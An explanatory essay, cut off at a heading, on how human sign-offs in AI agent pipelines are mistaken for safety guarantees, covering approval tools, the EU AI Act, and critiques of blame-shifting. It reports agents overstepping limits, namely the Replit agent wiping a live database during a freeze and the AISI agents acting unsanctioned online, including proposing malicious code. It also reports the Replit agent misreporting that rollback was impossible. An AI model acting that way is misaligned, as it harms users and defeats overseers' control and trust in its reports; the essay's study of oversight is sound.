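# How human sign-offs in AI agent pipelines get mistaken for safety guarantees

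## What a human approval in an agent pipeline records

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending email. A person gives it a goal and the agent works out the steps, often changing them as results come in. An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which agents, programs and people pass work to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an ordinary example in which an assistant fetches a set of records, drafts a report from them, hands the review to another agent and sends the result to a particular recipient. The reviewing agent is a subagent, meaning an agent that receives its task from another agent instead of from a person.

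An approval, or sign-off, is any recorded human act that lets an agent pipeline continue, whatever the person meant by it. Clicking "Allow", typing "ok" and signing a release form all count. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to accept or reject individual operations while the agent runs.

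An agent pipeline needs only a yes or a no from the approver to continue, and it often stores little else. The entry can be the same whether the approver skimmed the text or spent a morning testing it. Other agents, auditors and customers who later read the entry may take it as a guarantee of safety, which the approver may never have meant to give.

### Where people approve

The smallest thing a person approves is a single action. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and shows an approval prompt asking the user to allow or refuse the action. Wang and colleagues point out that one coding task can produce dozens of these prompts. People who answer many similar prompts pay less attention to each, which is called approval fatigue. Some prompts also involve more than one decision.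 For certain shell commands, Claude Code offers the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and hands later checks to a second AI model, so the same click also determines how Claude Code will treat actions the user has not seen yet.

People also approve plans. The agent writes down what it intends to do, and the user accepts the plan or asks for changes. In Claude Code, accepting the plan also sets how closely the user will supervise the work that follows, since one option keeps a prompt for every edit and another drops the routine prompts. Shift+Tab normally takes the user out of planning mode, but it approves the plan if the approval prompt is open. In Jules, Google's coding agent, a plan can be approved with nobody present. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* tells users that if they navigate away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. Since January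 2026 a second agent has reviewed the plans that need no human intervention, and Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. This review may well improve the plans, but it doesn't mean that a person approved them. Rejections can be automatic too, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. In the coding tool Cursor, the reply says, a request to change modes expires after 15 seconds, and if the user is in another window the agent receives a rejection that nobody made.

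People usually approve code changes in a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it is merged into the main code. GitHub's *Giving reviews* lists three decisions: "Comment" gives feedback without approving, "Request changes" asks for fixes, and "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge. Reviewers can also mark a file "Viewed", which collapses it and moves a progress bar. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a separate button, "Approve and run workflows", which only allows automated jobs to run on a change made by GitHub's coding agent. A person can press it to find out whether the tests pass, before forming any view of the code.

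The source of an approval is just as easy to misread. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user who receives finished work from the agent can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. An AI reviewer's approval can count if administrators turn the feature on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

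The last sign-off comes at release, when a change goes into service. Jira, Atlassian's tool for tracking work, can hold a release until a named person signs off, and *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* notes that the record then shows who decided and when. Under GitHub's "required reviewers" rule, an organization can list up to six people or teams, but only one has to approve, and that reviewer needs only read access. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* adds that administrators can bypass the rule by default and that outside monitoring services can supply approvals automatically.

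### What one click can mean

At any of these four places, the same click can stand for very different claims. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The text reached the person | A delivery or display record |
| Read | The person went through the text | The person's own statement, or signs of reading such as time spent |
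| Understood | The person knows what the action will do | A correct restatement, or answers to questions about it |
| Reviewed against a stated standard | The person compared it with named criteria | The criteria, the material examined and the findings |
| Authorized | Someone entitled to do so permits a specified action | Identity, role, the exact action and its conditions |
| Accepted responsibility for | The person agrees to answer for the result | An explicit undertaking by that person |
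| Judged safe | The person examined the risks and found them acceptable | The risks considered, the tests, the reasons and the intended use |

An acknowledgement, in the top row of this table, is a statement that something arrived or that someone read it, with no judgment of its merits. Authorization is permission for a specified action from someone entitled to give it. An endorsement of safety, in the bottom row, is a statement that the signer examined the risks and judged them acceptable.

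The rows are ordered by how much a later reader can rely on each claim, but a claim does not always include the ones before it. A manager may authorize a change without reading it, and a safety engineer may judge the same change safe without having the power to authorize it. Evidence for one row therefore does not by itself establish another, in either direction.

Older communication systems separate some of these claims. *Message Disposition Notification* (ed. Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the internet standard for email read receipts, defines "displayed" to mean that the mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, with no guarantee that anyone read or understood it. The same line of the receipt must also state whether the user ordered the action or software performed it automatically. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), the US aviation regulator's list of radio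 terms, defines "acknowledge" as a request to confirm both receipt and understanding. "Roger" confirms only receipt, while "wilco" also confirms understanding and promises compliance. Touring Machine Company's *Roger and Wilco* quotes the glossary's warning that "roger" should not be used to answer a yes-or-no question. None of the three terms indicates whether the instruction was a good one.

Agent software has borrowed the language of acknowledgement, sometimes for safety checks. *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, describes a field for safety checks that the developer has acknowledged. The field shows that a developer noted a warning, but not whether they then looked into it.

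Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for agent builders, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision, the reviewer's reasons and any escalation. The identity and operation help to show authorization, provided that somebody also checks the reviewer's role. The two times show the longest the reviewer could have spent reading. A four-second gap rules out a careful look at a ten-page plan, but a two-hour gap doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since they may have been doing something else. AWS also warns that approval is a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the data behind it or its likely consequences. Apart from the reasons, the log of such an approval would have the same fields filled in as the log of a real review.

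Other designs record more or less than this. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work with spatial data, also records the evidence the approver viewed and the exact revision of the task they authorized. Plannotator is a tool for reviewing agents' plans. According to its user guidance, its Approve button responds only to the current session and records neither identity nor authorization. *Guarded Commits* (2026) observes that the evidence a reviewer looked at rarely becomes a fixed part of the workflow. It also describes a separation between approving an action and carrying it out. The person who approved a merge on GitHub used to hold the login session that carried it out. Now an agent may hold that credential while the human reads the change somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without the human's approval.

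### An invented example: the migration plan

In this invented case, a retailer's agent proposes a database migration, a change to a database's structure that may rewrite or delete existing data. It plans to back up the customer table, copy the delivery addresses into a new table and delete the old column. It posts this plan in a chat window on Monday morning.

1. The operator answers "read it, thanks". Taken at face value, this shows that the plan arrived and that the operator read it. It is an acknowledgement.
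2. The agent writes a summary of the morning's work, with the line "plan reviewed". The agent has added a review. Nobody had named a standard for one, such as a tested backup or a way to undo the change.
3. A subagent receives the task under the heading "approved plan". The heading adds permission, which the operator never gave and perhaps had no power to give. The subagent does not see the chat. It writes the migration script and leaves out the backup.
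4. On Thursday the script goes live together with two unrelated changes, and the deployment log marks the release "human-approved". The label now suggests that a person stands behind all of it. No person has seen the script or the other two changes.
5. The quarterly report counts the release among the company's human safety checks. This adds a judgment that the risks were acceptable.

Each wording stays fairly close to the one before, and nobody had to lie. But nobody added any evidence along the way, so at the end of the quarter the only evidence is still three words in a chat window.

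In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a migration against a live database during a code freeze and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists what was missing, including human review of the exact migration before it ran. The agent's own account was the only record, and part of it was false. The agent reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore later worked.

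Some tools would stop the invented case partway. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocks production migrations by default. To lift such a block in conversation, a user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "Read it, thanks" would not be enough. The same model checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts. Even so, Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and a check inside the coding tool can't control what someone later writes in a quarterly report.

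### Five ways the meaning shifts

The most visible change in the example is that the claim became stronger, going from "read" to "reviewed", then "approved", and finally a safety check. This moved the approval into higher rows of the table without any of the evidence those rows require.

The approval's scope, meaning the actions, objects, period and conditions it covers, also widened. The operator had read about one migration, but the label in the log covered a release with two other changes. Zhou and Zhang write more generally that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may still have no authority to send it to anyone. The slides from UT Austin give a stricter rule, under which an approval applies to one exact effect in one exact state and never to a goal.

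An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it, even if its wording stays the same. If someone approves an action on a customer table on Monday and the agent carries it out on Thursday, other programs may have changed the table in between. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with simulated banking tasks in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. A user approved a transfer on condition that a set reserve stayed in the account, and another authorized payment then went through before the agent resumed. With each of three AI models, the transfer went ahead in all four such approved runs, although the condition no longer held.

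A separate problem is that the approved object can change within seconds. The operator read a plan that included a backup, but the script that ran didn't include one. GitHub handles the equivalent case for code by dismissing approvals from Copilot or human reviewers when new commits arrive. On a smaller scale, the sample code in OpenAI's guide to agents that operate a browser rechecks a button's position just before the click, in case the page has changed since the approval.

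The remaining shift is in audience. The operator wrote "read it" to an agent, in a chat where that was an adequate reply. Readers of the quarterly report don't know about that chat and have their own reasons for wanting to know whether someone checked the release, so the same phrase can mislead them even when it is quoted exactly.

Although all five shifts begin with a true record, some records are false from the start, and more careful reading would not correct them. Deng and colleagues also replayed public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, choosing Approve in one run and Reject in the other. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. One of those four followed its rejection branch correctly and then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

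### Four views of what approval is worth

People who build and study these systems disagree about what to do with human approval. Some would require it for consequential actions, because only a person can say what they want. Critics reply that a sign-off shifts blame onto the signer more than it prevents harm. Others would leave routine approvals to automated checks and reserve human review for the few decisions where it changes the outcome. Still others would keep the approvals and record exactly what each one covers. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether people catch dangerous requests when they see them, whether later readers take an approval to cover more than the signer meant, and whether better records and interfaces can prevent this.

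## The case for requiring human approval

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that a few kinds of action, such as paying an invoice, deleting customer records or writing to a regulator, do enough damage when they go wrong that an agent should wait until someone entitled to decide has agreed. Regulators in Europe and Singapore and several companies that sell tools for building agents hold some version of this view. Supporters can still accept that reviewers get tired and sometimes miss things.

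### What a person adds

An agent works from its instructions, the files it can open and the results its tools return. People who run a business know a good deal that was never written down, or that has changed since it was. In the hypothetical migration from the last section, a database administrator might know that the auditors need the old address column until Friday. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes with the information it has, but it still wouldn't know about the auditors unless someone told it. An approval prompt gives someone the chance to tell it.

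Sometimes an action requires a decision that no automated check can make, however good it is. A check can establish that a payment goes to a known supplier and stays under a limit. But if the company is disputing that supplier's invoice, only someone with authority over the money can decide whether to pay this month.

This argument is stronger when the approver can do more than answer yes or no. The agent toolkit LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. AWS describes a "return of control" mode in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents, that hands the proposed action back to the surrounding application so that someone can edit or refuse it. An approver who corrects the recipient of a payment gives the agent information it lacked. The correction is also better evidence that the approver read the request than a click on "Allow" would be.

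The second advantage is the pause itself. Refusing a payment before it leaves takes a minute, while getting the money back may take weeks or prove impossible. Whether the pause is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *r* the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses), *L* the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay and good actions wrongly refused. Review pays for itself when

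*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful and that reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. If a harmful action costs $200,000, each review prevents an average of $100 in losses, so a $10 review is worth its cost. If a harmful action costs $200, the same review prevents only ten cents in losses and isn't worth its cost. But if reviewers catch almost no harmful actions, approval is worth almost nothing however large the possible loss, so how often people actually refuse what agents propose has to be measured.

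Supporters also want a person who can answer for the decision. Someone who must sign off on a deletion has a reason to check the backup first, and investigators know whom to ask after an accident. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, notes in its framework for AI agents that many parties may be involved in an agent at different stages, which diffuses accountability. It wants organizations to define each party's responsibilities, including those of outside vendors. Naming an approver is useful only if that person had the information and the power to refuse, and critics reply that it often just determines who takes the blame.

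### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An agent does not become high-risk just because it can run commands or send email.

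According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
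- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve an action before it happens, and the word "approval" does not appear in the article. Depending on the risk, a provider might meet these duties with good monitoring and a stop button. The closest requirement to a sign-off applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

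The organizations that use such systems, called deployers, have their own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This makes the accountability argument a legal requirement, and it demands more than many approval prompts do. A junior employee who can click "Allow" but would get into trouble for clicking "Deny" lacks the authority the article requires.

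The AI Act is unusual among statutes in mentioning automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness is a modest target, because an overseer can read a provider's warning in the manual and still accept every recommendation. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no catch rate that would show whether the oversight works.

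Article 14 also does not treat a person's agreement as proof that an action is safe. Its stated aim is to "prevent or minimise" risks, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so lawmakers meant oversight to be one layer of protection among several. Even the two-person rule covers only identification. Two officers who confirm a face match do not judge the risks of what happens next. A vendor that described an agent's actions as "safe because humans approve them under Article 14" would be claiming a guarantee that the law does not provide.

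These duties are also not yet in force. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

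### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

In one case from the summer of 2026, a person's refusal clearly mattered. The case is described in the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in a single run.

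In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and asked a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, and it warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the refusal happened outside the test, in a real project, and is close to what supporters of approval have in mind. The agent could propose the change but needed the maintainer's agreement to get it accepted. The maintainer knew the project and had no stake in the agent finishing its task. An employee answering the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon from their own coding agent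 is in a weaker position, since they set the task and want it done.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such attempts. AISI reported that some of the attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A more capable agent might have got past the same reviewer. AISI's staff learned of the activity from a security alert about unusual data transfers, after the agents had acted. The institute credits human review with helping to limit the damage, but it has chosen not to depend on it and is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

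An agent seeking approval has an incentive to describe its request favourably, so a reviewer who sees only that description is poorly placed to refuse. Anyone reviewing a code change should at least read the code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Companies sometimes add approvals after something breaks. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Dave Treadwell, the Amazon executive in charge of the technology behind its online store, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. As worded, the rule would not cover a senior engineer's own AI-assisted work or a change that a junior engineer made without AI.

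The trigger was four high-severity incidents on the retail website in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In one of them, an outage of about six hours, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

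Amazon disputes much of this. In its public response, it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. The Financial Times saw an early version of a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and reported that the phrase was gone before the meeting. Because the two sides disagree about whether the rule exists, nobody can cite it as evidence that such rules work.

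Amazon does confirm that it added a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", after a separate interruption at its cloud business that involved its AI coding tool Kiro. Production means the live systems that customers use. Amazon attributes that incident to misconfigured access controls, which it says can happen with any developer tool. The rule therefore depends on which systems an engineer is about to access, whether or not AI helped with the work.

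In the one retail incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was already a human check between the tool and the website, but did not know the page was out of date. A senior colleague might have known, as the argument from context suggests, but only if the request for sign-off showed where the advice came from. Amazon instead blames systems that let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting the spread would have helped even if every reviewer had missed the mistake.

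### Tiered approval

Critics of mandatory approval usually point to approval fatigue. A person who has allowed forty harmless commands will probably not study the next one. Supporters respond with tiered approval, in which the agent takes routine actions alone and stops only for those that are irreversible or high-stakes. A prompt about a trivial action affects the sum above in two ways, by taking a few seconds of the reviewer's time and by lowering the catch rate for the prompts that matter.

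AWS has published one such scheme for the actions agents take. Its *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* describes another for changes to the agents themselves.

| Risk | Action by an agent | Change to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading data: no approval | Small wording changes to its instructions, logging settings: automated tests only |
| Medium | Low-risk writes: one reviewer | New tool connections, restructured instructions, adjusted model settings: tests and peer review |
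| High | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders: stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel | More autonomy, new kinds of tool, a different model, altered safety limits: tests, then approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

Suppose an agent finishes a job in 40 actions: 30 reads, 8 small edits and 2 deletions. Under the scheme for actions, a person sees requests for only the 10 edits and deletions, and only the deletions get the strictest treatment. For changes to agents, automated tests run first, so people don't spend time reviewing a change that has already failed.

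Developers' practices vary widely. OpenAI designed its browser agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to work on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watched, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. IMDA's framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual agent behaviour and limits set by users. Some organizations review actions in batches or monitor the agent as it works so they can step in, and some use a second AI system to help with oversight.

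All of this depends on sorting actions correctly, which is hard. AWS warns against leaving the sorting to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because a hostile document could cause the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules instead, which can also use signals such as the time of day or a burst of similar requests. But if the rules check only one action at a time, an agent can still cause harm through a series of small edits, none of which looks serious alone.

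Standing permissions cause a similar problem. To avoid many prompts, a reviewer can approve a pattern of action once and let the agent repeat it without asking, but the reviewer then never sees the individual actions. AWS recommends limiting each permission to a specific command or resource and keeping it revocable. It advises against blanket permissions for a whole type of action because they effectively remove human oversight of that type.

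Many developers also want to relax approvals as an agent builds up a good record, which is sensible up to a point because a reliable agent needs less checking. But *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. The record that justifies fewer approval prompts may therefore make people less careful with the ones that remain. IMDA recommends regular audits to check that human oversight still works. An organization could do this by adding a few known-bad requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

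Tiering doesn't settle what happens when nobody answers an approval request. For an agent's high-risk actions, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. For low-risk changes to an agent, it allows automatic approval after a timeout. That may be a reasonable way to keep work moving, but, as with the timer in Jules, the log should show that no person approved the change.

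Approvers in the top tier also need to know what to check. AWS lists approval steps without stated pass criteria as a common mistake, because reviewers then have no objective standard and reach inconsistent decisions. For the two deletions in the example, the criteria might require a backup that someone has restored successfully and a list of the programs that still use the data. A reviewer would then have a concrete reason to reject a deletion that lacked either one.

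## The case that approvals shift blame more than they prevent harm

A reviewer with clear criteria can still sign off without applying them. Critics of human approval think this happens often enough that requiring a sign-off mainly gives an organization someone to blame when things go wrong, and an excuse to deploy a system it should have fixed or abandoned.

### Green's argument

The fullest version of this criticism concerns governments, which use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, who gets benefits and which families child services should investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for a person to oversee such decisions. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, which is also when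 an approval prompt appears. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize the official's freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and seven specify "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these documents ask of them. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click to approve each one. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they do so when it is wrong, and most of the research Green reviews suggests they don't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from an algorithm's advice, but frequently to detain defendants it recommended releasing. Several of the policies recommend explaining the algorithm's output to the reviewer, but in some experiments explanations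 made people trust wrong recommendations more.

One reason to doubt that approvals prevent much harm is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green points out that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

If required human oversight fails but people believe it works, they accept systems they would otherwise have rejected. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change it, the court's worries about errors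 and due process return. The evidence gives little reason to think that a judge's discretion will resolve them.

The requirement also moves blame down the hierarchy. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a tool.

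### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. Green doesn't propose letting algorithms run without people. Some uses would be banned, including facial recognition by police. For the others, the right division of work between people and algorithms depends on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much the decision needs individual judgment.

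| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to check the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Green suggests testing people and the algorithm together in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because such studies are quick, and then with the professionals who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring after launch. Until it produces this evidence, everyone should assume the oversight doesn't work. The public or an elected body would then review the justification and could refuse it. Cambridge, Massachusetts,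 already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed it in an open meeting and approved it.

A company that runs agents doesn't answer to a city council, but it could accept the same burden of proof. Before counting an approval step as a safeguard, it would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch bad requests at their normal daily volume. An ordinary approval log isn't enough to calculate this, because it records how many requests people approved but not how many of those they should have refused.

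### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so control passed to the pilots, in a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. He should have pushed the nose down, but he kept pulling. The nose rose so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. After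 that, whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots made serious mistakes, but so did others. Airbus knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. The French investigators included training and the system's feedback to the crew among the causes, while American news reports focused on the crew. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

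In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal shifted the blame from the pilots to Air France and Airbus. It convicted both companies of manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Each must pay €225,000, the maximum fine. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) adds that a lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 and that both plan to appeal again.

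The outcome was different in another of Elish's cases, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Uber had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to step in. Federal investigators listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, but they named the driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause. The authorities say the driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down just before the crash. The defence says the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and the driver was looking at a work phone, using a messaging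 program for Uber employees. The moral crumple zone is a useful idea, but a person caught in one can still deserve a good part of the blame, as this driver did if the authorities are right.

Neither the pilots nor the safety driver had approved anything. Elish's closest example to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. Requiring the click would let the driver refuse a bad lane change, but it would also make the driver responsible for lane changes the car had planned. An agent's approval prompt has the same two effects. In the invented migration, if the company later needs the deleted addresses, investigators will find in the deployment log the operator who wrote "read it, thanks" and never saw the script, not whoever built a pipeline in which a subagent could drop the backup unnoticed.

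Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the press took up the story. This suggests that approvers are most likely to be blamed when a prompt shows them just enough for others to say they should have known. A long shell command does that, even if the person who clicked "Allow" couldn't have explained what it would do.

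### The foreclosure affidavits

In some US states, a company must prove its case in court to foreclose on a home. The mortgage servicer, which collects payments and handles defaults, files an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts such as how much the borrower owes. Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In a Maine case against the borrower Nicole Bradbury, he stated in his affidavit that he had the loan records under his "custody and control".

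The borrower's lawyer questioned Jeffrey Stephan under oath in June 2010. According to the transcript (Maine District Court, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010), he led a team of 14 people who printed documents, filled in blanks and stamped names. His training for the job had lasted three days and included no written materials. His only role in foreclosures was signing, and he did not remember signing the affidavit in front of him.

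Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. At 10,000 a month, a 40-hour week leaves about a minute for each. The ABA Journal describes his job as reading the documents for accuracy and legal justification, but neither he nor his team verified the information, and he signed without the notary whose presence the courts required. In a Florida case, a Chase employee admitted having no personal knowledge of the documents either, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

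Courts relied on these affidavits as evidence of what borrowers owed. Borrowers could have challenged them, but few contested a foreclosure, so nobody tested most of the statements. The practice became known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes it as having a small number of people sign large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

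After Stephan's admission, GMAC's parent company halted evictions in 23 states. Servicers across the country suspended foreclosures in September 2010, according to *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Bank of America said it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG, 2012). GMAC called the matter a "procedural error" in a statement carried by National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, and maintained that the affidavits' contents were accurate.

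Regulators found that GMAC's defence was partly right across the industry. For their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined 14 servicers with more than two-thirds of the market and read about 2,800 foreclosure files. They found that people who signed affidavits often had not checked them and did not know the facts they swore to. But the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers held the documents that gave them authority to foreclose. A limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was keeping up payments under a trial modification or was legally protected as a member of the armed forces. The regulators warned that they had read too few files to estimate the number of such cases nationally. They took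 enforcement action against all 14 servicers.

Most of the affidavits may therefore have been true, but their accuracy depended on GMAC's records, not on Stephan's signature. The foreclosures that should have been stopped often involved a recent change in the borrower's situation, which someone who read the file might have noticed.

GMAC later defended another kind of document that Stephan had signed, the assignment, which transfers a mortgage to a new holder. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Internal Doc Reveals GMAC Filed False Document in Bid to Foreclose* (2011) reports that a company spokeswoman argued that the signer of an assignment needs only the proper authority and does not have to be "a person with knowledge of any particular facts". If GMAC was right about the law, Stephan could sign an assignment and an affidavit without reading either, and the assignment would be valid but the affidavit would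 be false, because the signer of an affidavit claims to know the facts in it.

### Cigna's bulk denials

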